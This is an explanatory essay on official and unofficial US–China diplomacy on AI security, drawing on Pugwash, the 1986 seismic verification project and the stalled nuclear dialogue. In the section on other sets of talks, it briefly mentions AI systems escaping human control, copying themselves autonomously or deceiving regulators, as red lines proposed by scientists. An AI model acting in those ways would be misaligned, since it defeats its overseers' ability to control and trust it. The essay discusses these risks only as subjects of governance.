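# Track 1 and Track 2 diplomacy on AI security, and whether a direct technology channel can bypass multilateral talks

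## What are Track 1, Track 1.5 and Track 2 diplomacy?

Track 1 is official diplomacy, conducted by diplomats, ministers, heads of state and others with authority to speak for their governments. Track 2 consists of private meetings between scientists, scholars, retired officials and others from different countries who have no such authority, though the organisers often hope that officials will pay attention. Track 1.5 is a mix of the two, in which serving officials, usually acting in a private capacity, meet people from outside government.

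Americans and Chinese have used all three tracks to discuss the security of artificial intelligence (AI), which includes AI-assisted hacking, help with biological weapons and systems that escape human control. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) counts a dozen Track 1.5 and Track 2 discussions between Chinese and Western groups since 2023.

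The numbering goes back to *Foreign Policy According to Freud*, a 1981 article in the magazine *Foreign Policy* by William D. Davidson and Joseph Montville, who was then working at the US State Department. They had Americans and Russians in mind, and thought the two could talk constructively about subjects as different as arms limitation and the usefulness of covert action. They defined track two more by the participants' attitude than by who took part. The contacts were unofficial and unstructured, "always open-minded, often altruistic", and rested on the assumption that people in conflict will respond to good will and reasonableness. Davidson and Montville did not think such contacts could replace official diplomacy, with its posturing and implied threat of force.

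Montville later made the idea more practical. He recalls in *Track Two Diplomacy* (2006) that his 1987 essay described the unofficial track as "in no way a substitute" for relations between governments. It was meant to help official leaders by exploring possible solutions out of public view, without formal negotiation or bargaining for advantage. He also wanted it to educate public opinion so that leaders could take risks for peace more safely, a public role quite unlike that of a closed meeting of AI specialists.

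The purpose of these dialogues has held up better than the optimism about them. R. David Edelman, a former US official, has taken part for seven years in a dialogue on AI between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he describes the dialogue as a product of mutual interest, in the absence of mutual trust.

### How the tracks differ

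| | Track 1 | Track 1.5 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attends | Leaders, ministers, diplomats, other officials | Serving officials in a private capacity, with outside experts | Scholars, scientists, former officials, sometimes company staff |
| Whom they can commit | Their governments, within their instructions | Nobody | Nobody |
| What they produce | Treaties, joint statements, working arrangements, or only an exchange of views | Reactions to trial proposals, a sense of the other side's limits | Ideas, draft texts, personal relationships |
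| How confidential they are | The meeting is usually public knowledge, the contents often not | Closed doors | Closed doors, though participants may publish joint proposals |
| Who can disown the result | A government can, at the price of its word | A government can call its official's remarks personal | A government has nothing to disown |

Sources draw the line between Track 1.5 and Track 2 differently. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) reserves Track 2 for talks with no government participation, as does *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that runs such meetings. Others use the term more loosely. In *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, Peter Jones finds that Track 2 participants include people remote from official life, people who hold no office but are very close to their governments, and officials "acting in their private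 capacity". USIP would class talks that include such officials as Track 1.5.

A meeting in Beijing in August 2026 is an example of the mixed format of Track 1.5 diplomacy. According to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks met with American participants, including the Asia Society, a non-profit. The agenda covered AI, trade and political trust.

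Official authority is also limited, because a delegation can promise only what its government can carry out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes this problem in both Washington and Beijing, where the people who know how to test frontier models (those at or near the limit of current capability) often lack authority, while the agencies with authority lack the skill to test them. Even officials who could agree to something may not do so. At the Geneva meeting, roughly nine officials from each side talked for seven hours without reaching a concrete agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Seven Hours in Geneva Hotel Highlight US-China Struggle on AI* (2024).

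Unofficial participants cannot sign anything for a state, so they mostly bring home knowledge. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), Scott Kennedy, who takes part in talks run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, speaks of "a sort of road map" of each side's views and likely reactions. Jennifer Staats of USIP says officials can use Track 1.5 to try a policy idea on foreign counterparts and refine it before it enters the official process. Talks can also move from one track to another. According to Montville, the Oslo Accords of 1993 between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began with an unofficial initiative by a Norwegian scholar and ended as full official diplomacy.

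Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy who joined several Track 2 discussions on AI in the summer of 2026, told KPBS that participants in closed-door talks are more candid and feel no need to reach a public consensus. But while these talks are closed to the press and voters, the foreign participants still hear what is said. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) worry that participants might pass on know-how for building systems with offensive uses, or reveal how capable their country's systems are when their government would rather keep that secret. They might do so deliberately, to build trust, or accidentally, since it is hard to discuss which research areas companies are investing in without revealing something about what those companies can already do.

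Edelman says in the Brookings interview that governments have "total deniability" in Track 2. A government can adopt an idea it likes and freely ignore the rest, but the other side cannot rely on anything it hears. An official's presence in Track 1.5 probably makes deniability less clear, because foreign listeners will wonder whether a "personal" remark is a signal. In Track 1, a government can still change its mind or break its word, but its counterpart can point to the commitment it made.

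### Official or unofficial, and how many states

These tracks don't specify how many countries take part. NTI counts most United Nations (UN) negotiations as Track 1, along with talks between two countries. People often assume instead that anything outside the UN is informal and anything official is multilateral. A direct official link between Washington and Beijing is therefore Track 1 and bilateral. It bypasses the multilateral process, meaning talks open to many states under agreed procedures, without being Track 2.

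| | Two states | A few states | Open to all states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official (Track 1) | A Trump–Xi summit; the Beijing–Washington hotline | A UN group of governmental experts | A treaty negotiation at the UN |
| Mixed (Track 1.5) | The China–US dialogue of August 2026 | NTI's Global Enterprise on nuclear non-proliferation | UN conferences that admit outside experts |
| Unofficial (Track 2) | The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | The North East Asia Cooperation Dialogue | |

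The summit and the think-tank dialogue are easy to classify, as is the hotline, which is official and bilateral even though nobody meets. The UN expert group is harder. Governments choose its members and it works under UN authority, but only a limited number of states have a seat. Edelman, who was involved for years in such a group on cybersecurity, told Brookings that governments could adopt some of its conclusions or walk away. An official UN forum can therefore be close to a private seminar in how freely governments can disown the result. The North East Asia Cooperation Dialogue also takes some judgement to classify. Montville considers it Track 2, but it has brought together representatives of China, Japan, Russia, the two Koreas and the United States since 1993.

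American policy in September 2026 is hard to understand without separating how many states take part in talks from whether diplomats or academics conduct them. On 23 September, Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology official, told the UN Security Council that the United States would reject new global governance structures for AI but supported international dialogue, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. Two days later, the White House announced an official AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). This was consistent with Kratsios's position, because he had objected to a global regulator and a bilateral channel is not one. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has the opposite concern. Telegraph India's *We reject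 global AI governance* quotes his warning earlier in the year that AI's future "cannot be decided by a handful of countries". Both men were arguing about how many states should be involved, and neither was asking for academics to replace diplomats.

Adding more states to official talks does not bring in companies. Edelman told Brookings that in UN usage, "intergovernmental" generally means that companies and civil society are not invited. That mattered less for nuclear weapons, which states controlled. But private firms build the leading AI models, so an official meeting, whether of two countries or all of them, may lack the people who know the systems best unless governments bring them in as advisers or send them to a parallel Track 1.5 or Track 2 meeting.

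### Dialogue, negotiation, incident channel and back channel

A summit and a hotline fall in the same square of the grid but have little else in common, so it helps to ask what a given set of talks is for.

In a dialogue, the two sides exchange views and information without taking on obligations to each other, while in a negotiation each side's promise depends on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the official US–China talks to be a dialogue only. Technical experts from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce risks, and neither government would adopt a safety measure merely because the other had agreed to do the same. They contrast this with the view of Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who hopes for agreements that constrain China's AI development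 and, modestly, America's. Talks aimed at such agreements would be a negotiation, even if the two governments called them a dialogue.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. In MacCarthy and Schonander's interpretation, diplomats negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, while each country held to the policy for its own reasons. If they are right, talks can produce a public understanding without either side giving anything up, but such understandings are probably limited to restraints that each government was already willing to accept.

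An incident channel has the smaller purpose of letting one government warn the other of a serious AI event, or ask about one. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose a voluntary version that would carry factual, technical information and impose no enforceable commitments. The governments would handle accusations, intelligence exchange and wider disputes over AI policy through other channels. Karson and Koh distinguish their proposal from the existing hotlines, whose staff lack the expertise to judge what an AI incident means. Setting up even this limited channel takes some negotiation, since the two sides must agree on which events to report and who will answer.

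The term "back channel" has two meanings. USIP notes that people often apply it to Track 1.5 and Track 2 talks. Diplomats also use it for secret, official contact between people authorized to speak for their leaders. Unlike a professor at a Track 2 meeting, an envoy in this kind of back channel can make an offer on a president's behalf. The government can deny the contact until somebody leaks it.

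Quiet talks are not always secret. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, officials told the Los Angeles Times about quiet discussions of an emergency AI channel (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). One senior official said the channel's form and formality were still undecided.

### The claim for a dedicated AI channel

The disputed proposal is a standing official link between the United States and China for AI security alone, which could combine a regular dialogue with an incident channel. Part of its appeal is speed. Edelman suspects that international organisations will have even more trouble than national governments keeping up with AI, and he told Brookings that this is partly why he expects US–China talks to stay at the front of the global discussion. Karson and Koh argue that a small number of parties is easier to coordinate and brings fewer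 competing political agendas.

Supporters also hope to protect the channel from the two countries' other disputes. Thorbecke wants the governments to keep their AI talks separate from the wider economic contest, so that neither side trades tariff truces or chip access for promises about safety. This would avoid what diplomats call linkage, in which progress on one issue depends on concessions on another. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave US export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China, off the agenda.

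Taking a subject off the agenda does not stop an angry government from cancelling the meeting over it, though. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past efforts have turned into airings of grievances or stalled over unrelated issues.

The claim to test is that a dedicated AI channel would move faster than multilateral talks, and that Washington and Beijing could keep it running while they fight about everything else. A channel could have this speed without the insulation from other disputes, or the reverse. It might work quickly in calm months but stop in a crisis, or it might continue through every dispute without ever settling anything.

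## How do unofficial talks change what governments do?

People at a Track 2 meeting cannot commit their governments, so they can change policy only by giving officials an idea that the officials then adopt, a process usually called transfer. Experts from both countries usually start by trying out a proposal that neither government has to defend. They then argue until they mean the same thing by words such as "deterrence". Back home, some of them brief officials, and a few become officials themselves. Even then, it can take years before leaders want the idea.

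The idea can originate outside the talks. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces nuclear arms control to a group of American specialists who developed the idea within the United States. The US government then chose it as the basis for negotiating with Moscow, and it spread to the Soviet Union. Adler calls such a group an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about cause and effect and want the same policy.

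Supporters of the idea had to persuade two governments, starting with Washington, where some of the American supporters were already advising the president. Jerome Wiesner took up disarmament as a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee. He had directed the staff of a study that convinced him no defence could really protect Americans in a global nuclear war.

### Pugwash and missile defence

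The Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957, brought together leading scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union, their allies and non-aligned countries. American and Soviet scientists had almost nowhere else to discuss security policy at the time, according to *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (Rani, 2022). The Dartmouth Conferences, another unofficial US–Soviet series, began around 1960, but scholars tracing the debate over missile defence have concentrated on Pugwash and a smaller group that grew out of it.

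By 1964 a number of American scientists had decided that anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, would make both the United States and the Soviet Union less safe. If one side built a full defence, the other's cheapest response would be to build enough extra warheads to overwhelm it, which would speed up the arms race. Defences would also make a crisis more dangerous. A country that struck first would destroy many of its enemy's missiles, and its defences would then have to stop only a weakened reply, so each side would be tempted to fire first.

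The physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann gave a paper on missile defence and the arms race at the Pugwash conference that opened in Udaipur, India, on 27 January 1964. In conversations that year, American scientists also proposed a treaty to limit such systems, as the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel recounts in *Arms control physics* (1989). The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical in January but became more sympathetic later in the year, after further informal meetings with Americans. Two Americans who met him before and after credited those meetings with the change.

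His government was moving in the opposite direction. In November 1964 the Soviet military first paraded what looked like an anti-missile system, and more than seven years passed before the two countries signed a treaty.

During those years the scientists did most of their persuading in smaller meetings. In 1960, participants at a Pugwash conference in Moscow suggested a US–Soviet study group on arms control, and the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led its American side from 1962 to 1975. Kubbig's *Communicators in the Cold War* (1996) describes Pugwash as a valuable forum that was too large to have much political effect without this kind of offshoot. Jeremy Stone, later director of the Federation of American Scientists, went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for a treaty.

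Soviet leaders could hear the argument in several ways. Some of the Soviet scientists knew leaders personally, and others had superiors whom the leaders respected. At a conference in 1967, a leading scientist and a military official in the Soviet delegation disagreed about missile defence, and the political leadership heard about it. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group that December. The Soviet government had hoped to use Pugwash for propaganda and kept watch on its own delegates. Even this surveillance may have helped, because one delegate was a KGB agent who could have reported the discussions directly to the leaders.

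The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two defended sites, and two years later they cut this to one. Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), credits the scientists with much of the change in Moscow. He thinks Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign, but that none of these reasons was decisive without the scientists' warning that missile defences would be destabilising.

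There were many other reasons, and Adler lists the American lead in technology, the arrival of missiles carrying several warheads, and the Soviet wish for equal status, better relations and savings to spend on the civilian economy. Soviet leaders could also hear the case against missile defence from American officials. Rani found very little evidence that the scientists appealed to the leaders directly, though records of the advice those leaders received are scarce.

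Rani thinks two explanations are about equally likely. In the first, Soviet technical advisers had already given up on missile defence, so Moscow gave up little by signing the treaty and would have done so anyway. In the second, which is Evangelista's, enough optimism about the technology remained that the scientists' objections tipped the decision. Either way, the case is good evidence that Americans changed Soviet experts' minds, but much weaker evidence that those experts changed their government's decision. The Americans also brought the policy with them to Pugwash rather than devising it there.

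### The seismic agreement of 1986

In 1986 a smaller proposal led to working equipment in under seven weeks. President Carter had broken off official talks on banning all nuclear tests after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. President Reagan did not resume them, and his officials argued that nobody could verify a halt to testing. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests anyway, announcing a moratorium on 30 July 1985.

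That October the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov met von Hippel at a conference in Copenhagen. Velikhov suggested that, since Washington was not interested, a private organisation might like to check that the Soviet Union had really stopped. In *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (2013), von Hippel writes that he learned over the next few months that several Western groups were interested. In April 1986 he proposed inviting them to Moscow, and they met there in May.

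On 22 May the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed that scientists from both countries run seismic stations near each other's main test sites. By 28 May Velikhov had his government's approval for the basic idea, and the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed an agreement. Cochran, who negotiated it for the NRDC, recalls in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987) that the group raised about $1 million in three weeks and got an export licence in little more than a week. The American seismologists reached Moscow on 4 July and opened the first station with their Soviet colleagues on 9 July. By the end of August they had three stations, about 200 kilometres from the test site in Kazakhstan.

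Formal approval lagged behind the work. The CPSU Central Committee's *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), a resolution of the Soviet party leadership, is dated 9 July, the day the first station opened. Many members of the Politburo, the party's top body, disliked letting foreigners in. Velikhov later told von Hippel that Gorbachev had wondered whether to let the work go ahead, and that he had replied that the Americans were already there. Velikhov could probably get away with this because he was one of Gorbachev's close advisers, which von Hippel and his colleagues had not known when they began working with him in 1983.

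The party leaders also wanted the publicity. In the same resolution, they ordered an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda* and television pictures from a station. One of the American seismologists told the Los Angeles Times that the Soviets probably had reasons other than science, but that the team could still do valuable experiments.

One of those experiments bore on a dispute between the two governments. Washington had accused Moscow of probably breaking a 150-kiloton limit on underground tests, which the two countries had agreed in 1974. To estimate the size of a test, seismologists use a formula given by van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*:

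M = A + B log q + correction

Here M is the strength of the seismic waves, q is the explosive yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants based on past tests. The correction accounts for the rock under the test site. Hot rock deep below Nevada weakens the waves, so an explosion in Kazakhstan looks bigger than an equal one in Nevada. For an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula without a correction gave 300 kilotons. The new stations in Kazakhstan could record waves from Nevada tests whose true size the US government knew, which would help to determine the correction. Cochran reported that the early data were consistent with Soviet compliance.

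When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it made the team switch off the stations' instruments around each test. With delays in restarting them, the instruments were off about half the time that spring. Cochran did not think this spoiled the project, whose main purpose was to show that such instruments could detect secret tests. The shutdowns also meant that the Soviet government had to warn the Americans before announced tests.

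The project had a much harder time with the US government, which would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites in Nevada only if they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of the Reagan administration's preferred measuring method. The Soviet government refused. The seismologists instead got seven days in the United States and, while in California, chose the sites from slides, maps and rock samples.

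The NRDC did better with Congress. On 8 August 1986, a month after the first station opened, the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for a year for all but the smallest nuclear tests. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), several influential moderates saw the project as a sign that the Soviet attitude to verification might have changed. The measure was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. Congress imposed a moratorium in 1992, and American testing stopped that September.

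Von Hippel sees the seismic stations as part of the reason, because they made it harder to argue that nobody could verify a test ban. But in those same six years, radioactive leaks from two Soviet tests set off a protest movement in Kazakhstan, the Soviet Union collapsed, and France stopped testing. The official negotiators also agreed in 1990, after eight years of work, on better ways to check the 150-kiloton limit.

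Van der Vink and Paine think verification was never the main obstacle to a full ban, and that several US administrations wanted to keep testing. Paine worked for the NRDC, so he was hardly neutral, but the visa restrictions fit this explanation. Unofficial scientists could not make a president want a treaty, even though they could remove a technical objection in a few weeks.

### Nuclear talks with China

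American officials began sponsoring unofficial nuclear talks with China in 2004, hoping they would lead to official ones, but they never did. The talks were Track 1.5, and serving military officers took part. The two sides met about twice a year, usually in Beijing or Hawaii, and a Pentagon agency paid for nearly all of it. *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020), written by two long-time American participants, is the fullest assessment of the talks.

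Much of the early work went into agreeing on what terms meant. Chinese participants understood "deterrence" as something close to blackmail, and looked alarmed when an American spoke of strengthening it. The Americans used "strategic stability" to mean that neither side had reason to use nuclear weapons first or to start an arms race. The Chinese took it to mean the whole balance of power, and wondered whether Washington was trying to prevent China's rise. Santoro and Gromoll estimate that participants took four to five years to agree on basic concepts such as these, and three to five years to trust each other enough to talk frankly in side conversations. American and Chinese AI specialists have been meeting in some numbers only since 2023, and the systems they are discussing may become obsolete in less time than that.

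The Americans learned things they could not have read elsewhere, since China publishes little about its nuclear forces. They found out which subjects Beijing was reviewing, and from the late 2000s they saw members of the Chinese delegation disagree with each other. Officers from China's missile forces stayed away at first, then sat silently along the back wall, and later came to the table and presented papers.

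The Americans also learned that China most wanted the United States to promise to accept "mutual vulnerability", meaning that each country could always retaliate against the other. Senior Americans at the meetings said this was already a fact, but that no president could say so in public because Congress and allies such as Japan would object. Both sides therefore understood the problem quite well, but neither government changed its position.

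The United States repeatedly asked China for official talks. The two countries' presidents committed to a dialogue in 2006, but nothing sustained came of it. In 2010 the United States offered China a detailed official briefing on its new nuclear policy, and China declined. After a friendly summit between Presidents Obama and Xi in 2013, many Chinese participants in the unofficial talks said they would recommend official ones, and the organisers were ready to draft an agenda, but Beijing still refused.

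China was reluctant to hold official nuclear talks mainly because it had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and relied partly on secrecy to protect them. It expected American officials to press for details about its forces. Chinese participants also said that official talks would put nuclear weapons at the centre of the relationship, as had happened between Washington and Moscow. When Americans pointed out that even the Soviet Union had accepted intrusive inspections, the Chinese replied that Moscow could accept them because its arsenal matched America's.

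China did hold official talks on some nuclear issues. Li (2011) describes exchanges with the United States at several levels since the late 1980s, and thinks they mattered in the negotiations on a comprehensive test ban from 1994 to 1996. The two governments also worked together on a nuclear security centre near Beijing, which opened in 2016. China could cooperate on protecting nuclear material from terrorists without revealing how many missiles it had.

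By the mid-2010s, several of the Chinese experts openly supported official talks, and one complained that Beijing "was not listening to us". China then failed to host the meetings planned for Beijing in 2018 and 2019, and no missile officers came to Hawaii in May 2019. The American side suspended the dialogue after fifteen years.

| | Missile defence | Seismic stations | US–China nuclear dialogue |
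|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | First Pugwash conference, 1957 | Velikhov's suggestion to von Hippel, October 1985 | First round, 2004 |
| Experts reach an understanding | Head of Soviet delegation becomes more sympathetic during 1964 | Agreement signed 28 May 1986, six days after the proposal | Four to five years to settle basic terms |
| Governments act | ABM Treaty, 1972 | Soviet party leadership approves on 9 July 1986; US testing stops in 1992 | No sustained official talks by 2019 |
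| What the leaders wanted | Moscow wanted an arms agreement | Gorbachev wanted a test ban, Reagan did not | Beijing wanted to keep its forces secret |

### How far to trust the success stories

Researchers can rarely measure the effect of unofficial talks. Rani found few formal evaluations of Track 2 and only one statistical analysis, which linked Track 2 to better results in negotiations. Stephen Clare, who reviewed that analysis for the charity Founders Pledge, put little weight on it because it was not an experiment and may not have measured the right thing. More data would not solve the main problem, which is that governments are probably more willing to tolerate unofficial talks when they already have some interest in agreeing. Talks and treaties would therefore often appear together even if the talks achieved nothing.

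That leaves case studies, which tend to cover famous successes. A doctoral student working on arms control raised this with Rani and suggested listing all major Track 2 dialogues as a next step. Rani replied that the study was meant to find out how much good such talks can do at best. That aim makes sense if a few big successes account for most of the benefit, as John Halstead, also writing for Founders Pledge, has argued about many attempts to influence policy. A donor could then fund ten dialogues in the hope that one succeeds, but can't tell from the Pugwash case whether the odds are one in ten or one in a thousand.

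Much of the testimony also comes from people who took part. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, said in 1972 that governments had used proposals discussed at Pugwash to work out a series of treaties, including the ABM Treaty and those on biological weapons and nuclear proliferation. Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* repeats his list, but a participant's claim like this is weak evidence without internal government records. Evangelista looked for such records, and says in an essay for ISSF, a forum on security studies, that he gained access to the archives of the Academy of Sciences, the party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry in Moscow.

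Santoro and Gromoll were not outsiders either. Santoro helped to organise the China dialogue, and the agency that funded it also sponsored their review. Their judgement that both countries gained from the dialogue is therefore less convincing than their account of how it failed to produce official talks. An earlier review, *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China* (Wheeler, 2014), also found such meetings worth continuing, provided expectations were modest.

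Many Track 2 participants from authoritarian countries repeat the official line, at least at first, as critics often complain. In the early years the Chinese came with prepared talking points, above all on Taiwan, and the Soviet government tried to dictate what its scientists said at Pugwash. But access to leaders seems to have mattered more than freedom to speak. The Soviet scientists knew people at the top, even though they worked under surveillance. The Chinese participants became fairly candid but could not persuade Beijing to open official talks. Track 2 participants differ widely in their access, as Peter Jones found, so the label alone is a poor guide to whether anyone in power will listen.

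Timing may matter even more. Kubbig attributes Pugwash's success to raising an important subject at the right moment, building lasting networks, and looking for interests that the two sides shared. The China dialogue had the lasting network, but the two governments did not want the same thing on official talks about their nuclear forces.

An unofficial dialogue can give a government an excuse to avoid official talks. After years of American requests, the Chinese began to reply that official talks were unnecessary because the Track 1.5 meetings were regular and successful. Washington warned that it might stop supporting the dialogue, but Beijing did not change its position. When the United States carried out the warning, it gave up almost its only regular forum for discussing nuclear strategy with China. In *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (2022), Santoro argues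 that unofficial meetings should work towards official talks and then support them, but never replace them.

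## What have unofficial US–China talks on AI produced?

The best-documented unofficial talks on AI between Americans and Chinese began in 2019, more than four years before the two governments met on the subject. That July, after a session on AI at Tsinghua University's World Peace Forum, Brookings staff asked the former vice foreign minister who chaired Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) for a dialogue on AI and national security. The first round took place that October. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, described this request in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a webinar with participants from both teams.

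The teams had met fourteen times by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They meet in neutral countries. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation as private funders. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, has led the American team in recent years. The Chinese team is mostly academics and think-tank researchers, and includes two retired senior colonels.

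### How the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue works

Before the early rounds, each team sent the other memos. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, told the webinar that the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. If Americans believe that the Chinese don't know about these failures, they may expect China to rush unsafe weapons into service, and feel they must rush too. The memos weakened that argument, but they could show only that the Chinese experts, who do not buy China's weapons, understood the problem.

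Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote scenarios for the teams, and later war games in which Americans and Chinese played on the same side. She deliberately left it unclear which country had caused an accident, so nobody had to defend their own. The Chinese also wrote some of the scenarios. The differences between the two teams' choices showed which dangers worried each side most.

The teams also spent years on a glossary. Tsinghua CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024) records 64 terms proposed by the Chinese and 42 by the Americans, with a joint interpretation of 25. In February 2024 the teams discussed the first six, which included "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They published a glossary that August, nearly five years after their first meeting. That was quicker than the official glossary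 of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers published in 2022, which Xiao said had taken ten years.

For the first few years the teams published nothing, and Meserole thinks this helped them to trust each other. They have since published several sets of essays. In 2026 members of both teams wrote about terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors who might misuse AI. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, makes three proposals:

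- The two countries could agree on safety guidelines for AI models, so that attackers can't simply switch to whichever country's models have the weakest safeguards.
- They could share information about people who have tried to misuse models, including examples of what they typed and what the model answered.
- They could set up emergency channels, in case somebody attacks one country and makes it look like the work of the other.

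Three colleagues replied to him. One of them, Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings, likes the proposals but doubts that they are enough, partly because laboratories and computers are harder to spot than nuclear facilities. He thinks the major powers would also have to stop using advanced technology against each other. Although his essay is about criminals and terrorists, it ends by urging China and Taiwan to settle their dispute, which is also the most dangerous one between the United States and China.

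Qi Haotian of Peking University would start with small steps, such as each country separately adopting safeguards to keep AI from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Zheng Lefeng of CISS argues that cooperation between the two countries is necessary but far from enough, since attackers can use the least regulated systems anywhere. Zheng wants Washington and Beijing to agree on limits first and then take them to the UN.

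### Three other sets of talks

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together prominent scientists, such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from Tsinghua. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes their statements at length. In 2023 the scientists asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also wanted governments to define "red lines" and to be able to shut down every copy of an AI system that crossed one. At a meeting in Beijing in 2024 they named some of these lines, including systems that copy themselves autonomously or deceive regulators. These proposals are much more specific than anything the two governments have agreed, though enforcing red lines is harder than agreeing to them.

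In May 2024, around the time of the official talks in Geneva, another group met in Thailand to discuss military AI. Two American participants described its work in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. One was Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and the other was a former senior official who spoke anonymously.

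The former official said the Chinese participants had preferred to discuss broad principles, so the Americans gave them cases to work through. In one, a fault in a weapon's algorithm causes it to hit another country's plane and kill the pilot. The participants soon saw that nobody would believe this was an accident if it happened at a tense moment. The government responsible would need to have tested the weapon openly enough to make an accident credible, and then investigate in a way the other country could trust.

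The group was therefore drafting guidelines for testing weapons and investigating accidents, and the Americans hoped to finish them in Thailand. The discussions could be rough. A Chinese official once suggested that a weapon needed to be only 75% safe, and asked whether that would mean "One dead American?" The former official acknowledged that this may have been a joke.

The Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing on 25 August 2026 was much broader. The International Department of the Chinese Communist Party hosted it with the Asia Society, and about 40 people took part. It was the third round of a series that began in 2023, according to Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026). All the government staff mentioned in Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) were Chinese, while the Americans came from business and strategic circles. A proposal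 made there could therefore reach officials in Beijing more directly than those in Washington.

AI seems to have mattered more to the American guests than to their host. Lianhe Zaobao's *中美举行1.5轨对话 围绕新时代中美务实合作交流* (2026), which draws on the department's press release, reports that Liu Haixing, the head of the department, named trade, health, agriculture, tourism, culture, law enforcement and local exchanges as areas for cooperation. The areas the Americans named included AI, medicine and food security. None of the three outlets reported a specific proposal on AI.

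### What can rivals safely discuss?

One way to choose topics is to look for those on which the two countries already agree. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024, including government policies, technical standards and company papers. They read the documents in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or the kind of regulation discussed. They then rated the overlap between the countries on each subject as "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if there were also important differences, and "weak" if most of it diverged.

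They found strong overlap on the need for reliable systems, on telling users how systems work, on consulting a wide range of groups, and on using AI to improve safety. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and model testing, and weak on privacy and legal liability. The two countries thus agreed most on fairly uncontroversial subjects.

Some of the moderate overlap may be smaller than it appears. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for information about hazardous chemicals, but classed it as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. The American documents focused more on whether a model makes a weapon easier to build than it would be with the internet alone. Both governments could truthfully say that they test for chemical risks while measuring different things.

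Much of the American evidence came from a 2023 executive order by President Biden, which the US government has since rescinded. The researchers also point out that common ground doesn't show where talks would be most valuable. They would have official talks cover tests for dangerous capabilities and the spread of models to non-state actors. Unofficial meetings could discuss newer ideas, such as registering powerful models or basing rules on how much computing power developers use to train them.

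Guest and Williams begin with the risk that participants might pass on know-how or reveal their country's capabilities. This risk applies even to talks about safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes a model easier to control but also more useful, including to a foreign military. Safety testing can also reveal what a model can do. Foreign participants who learn that a company has just begun testing its models for a particular dangerous capability may conclude that the models now have it.

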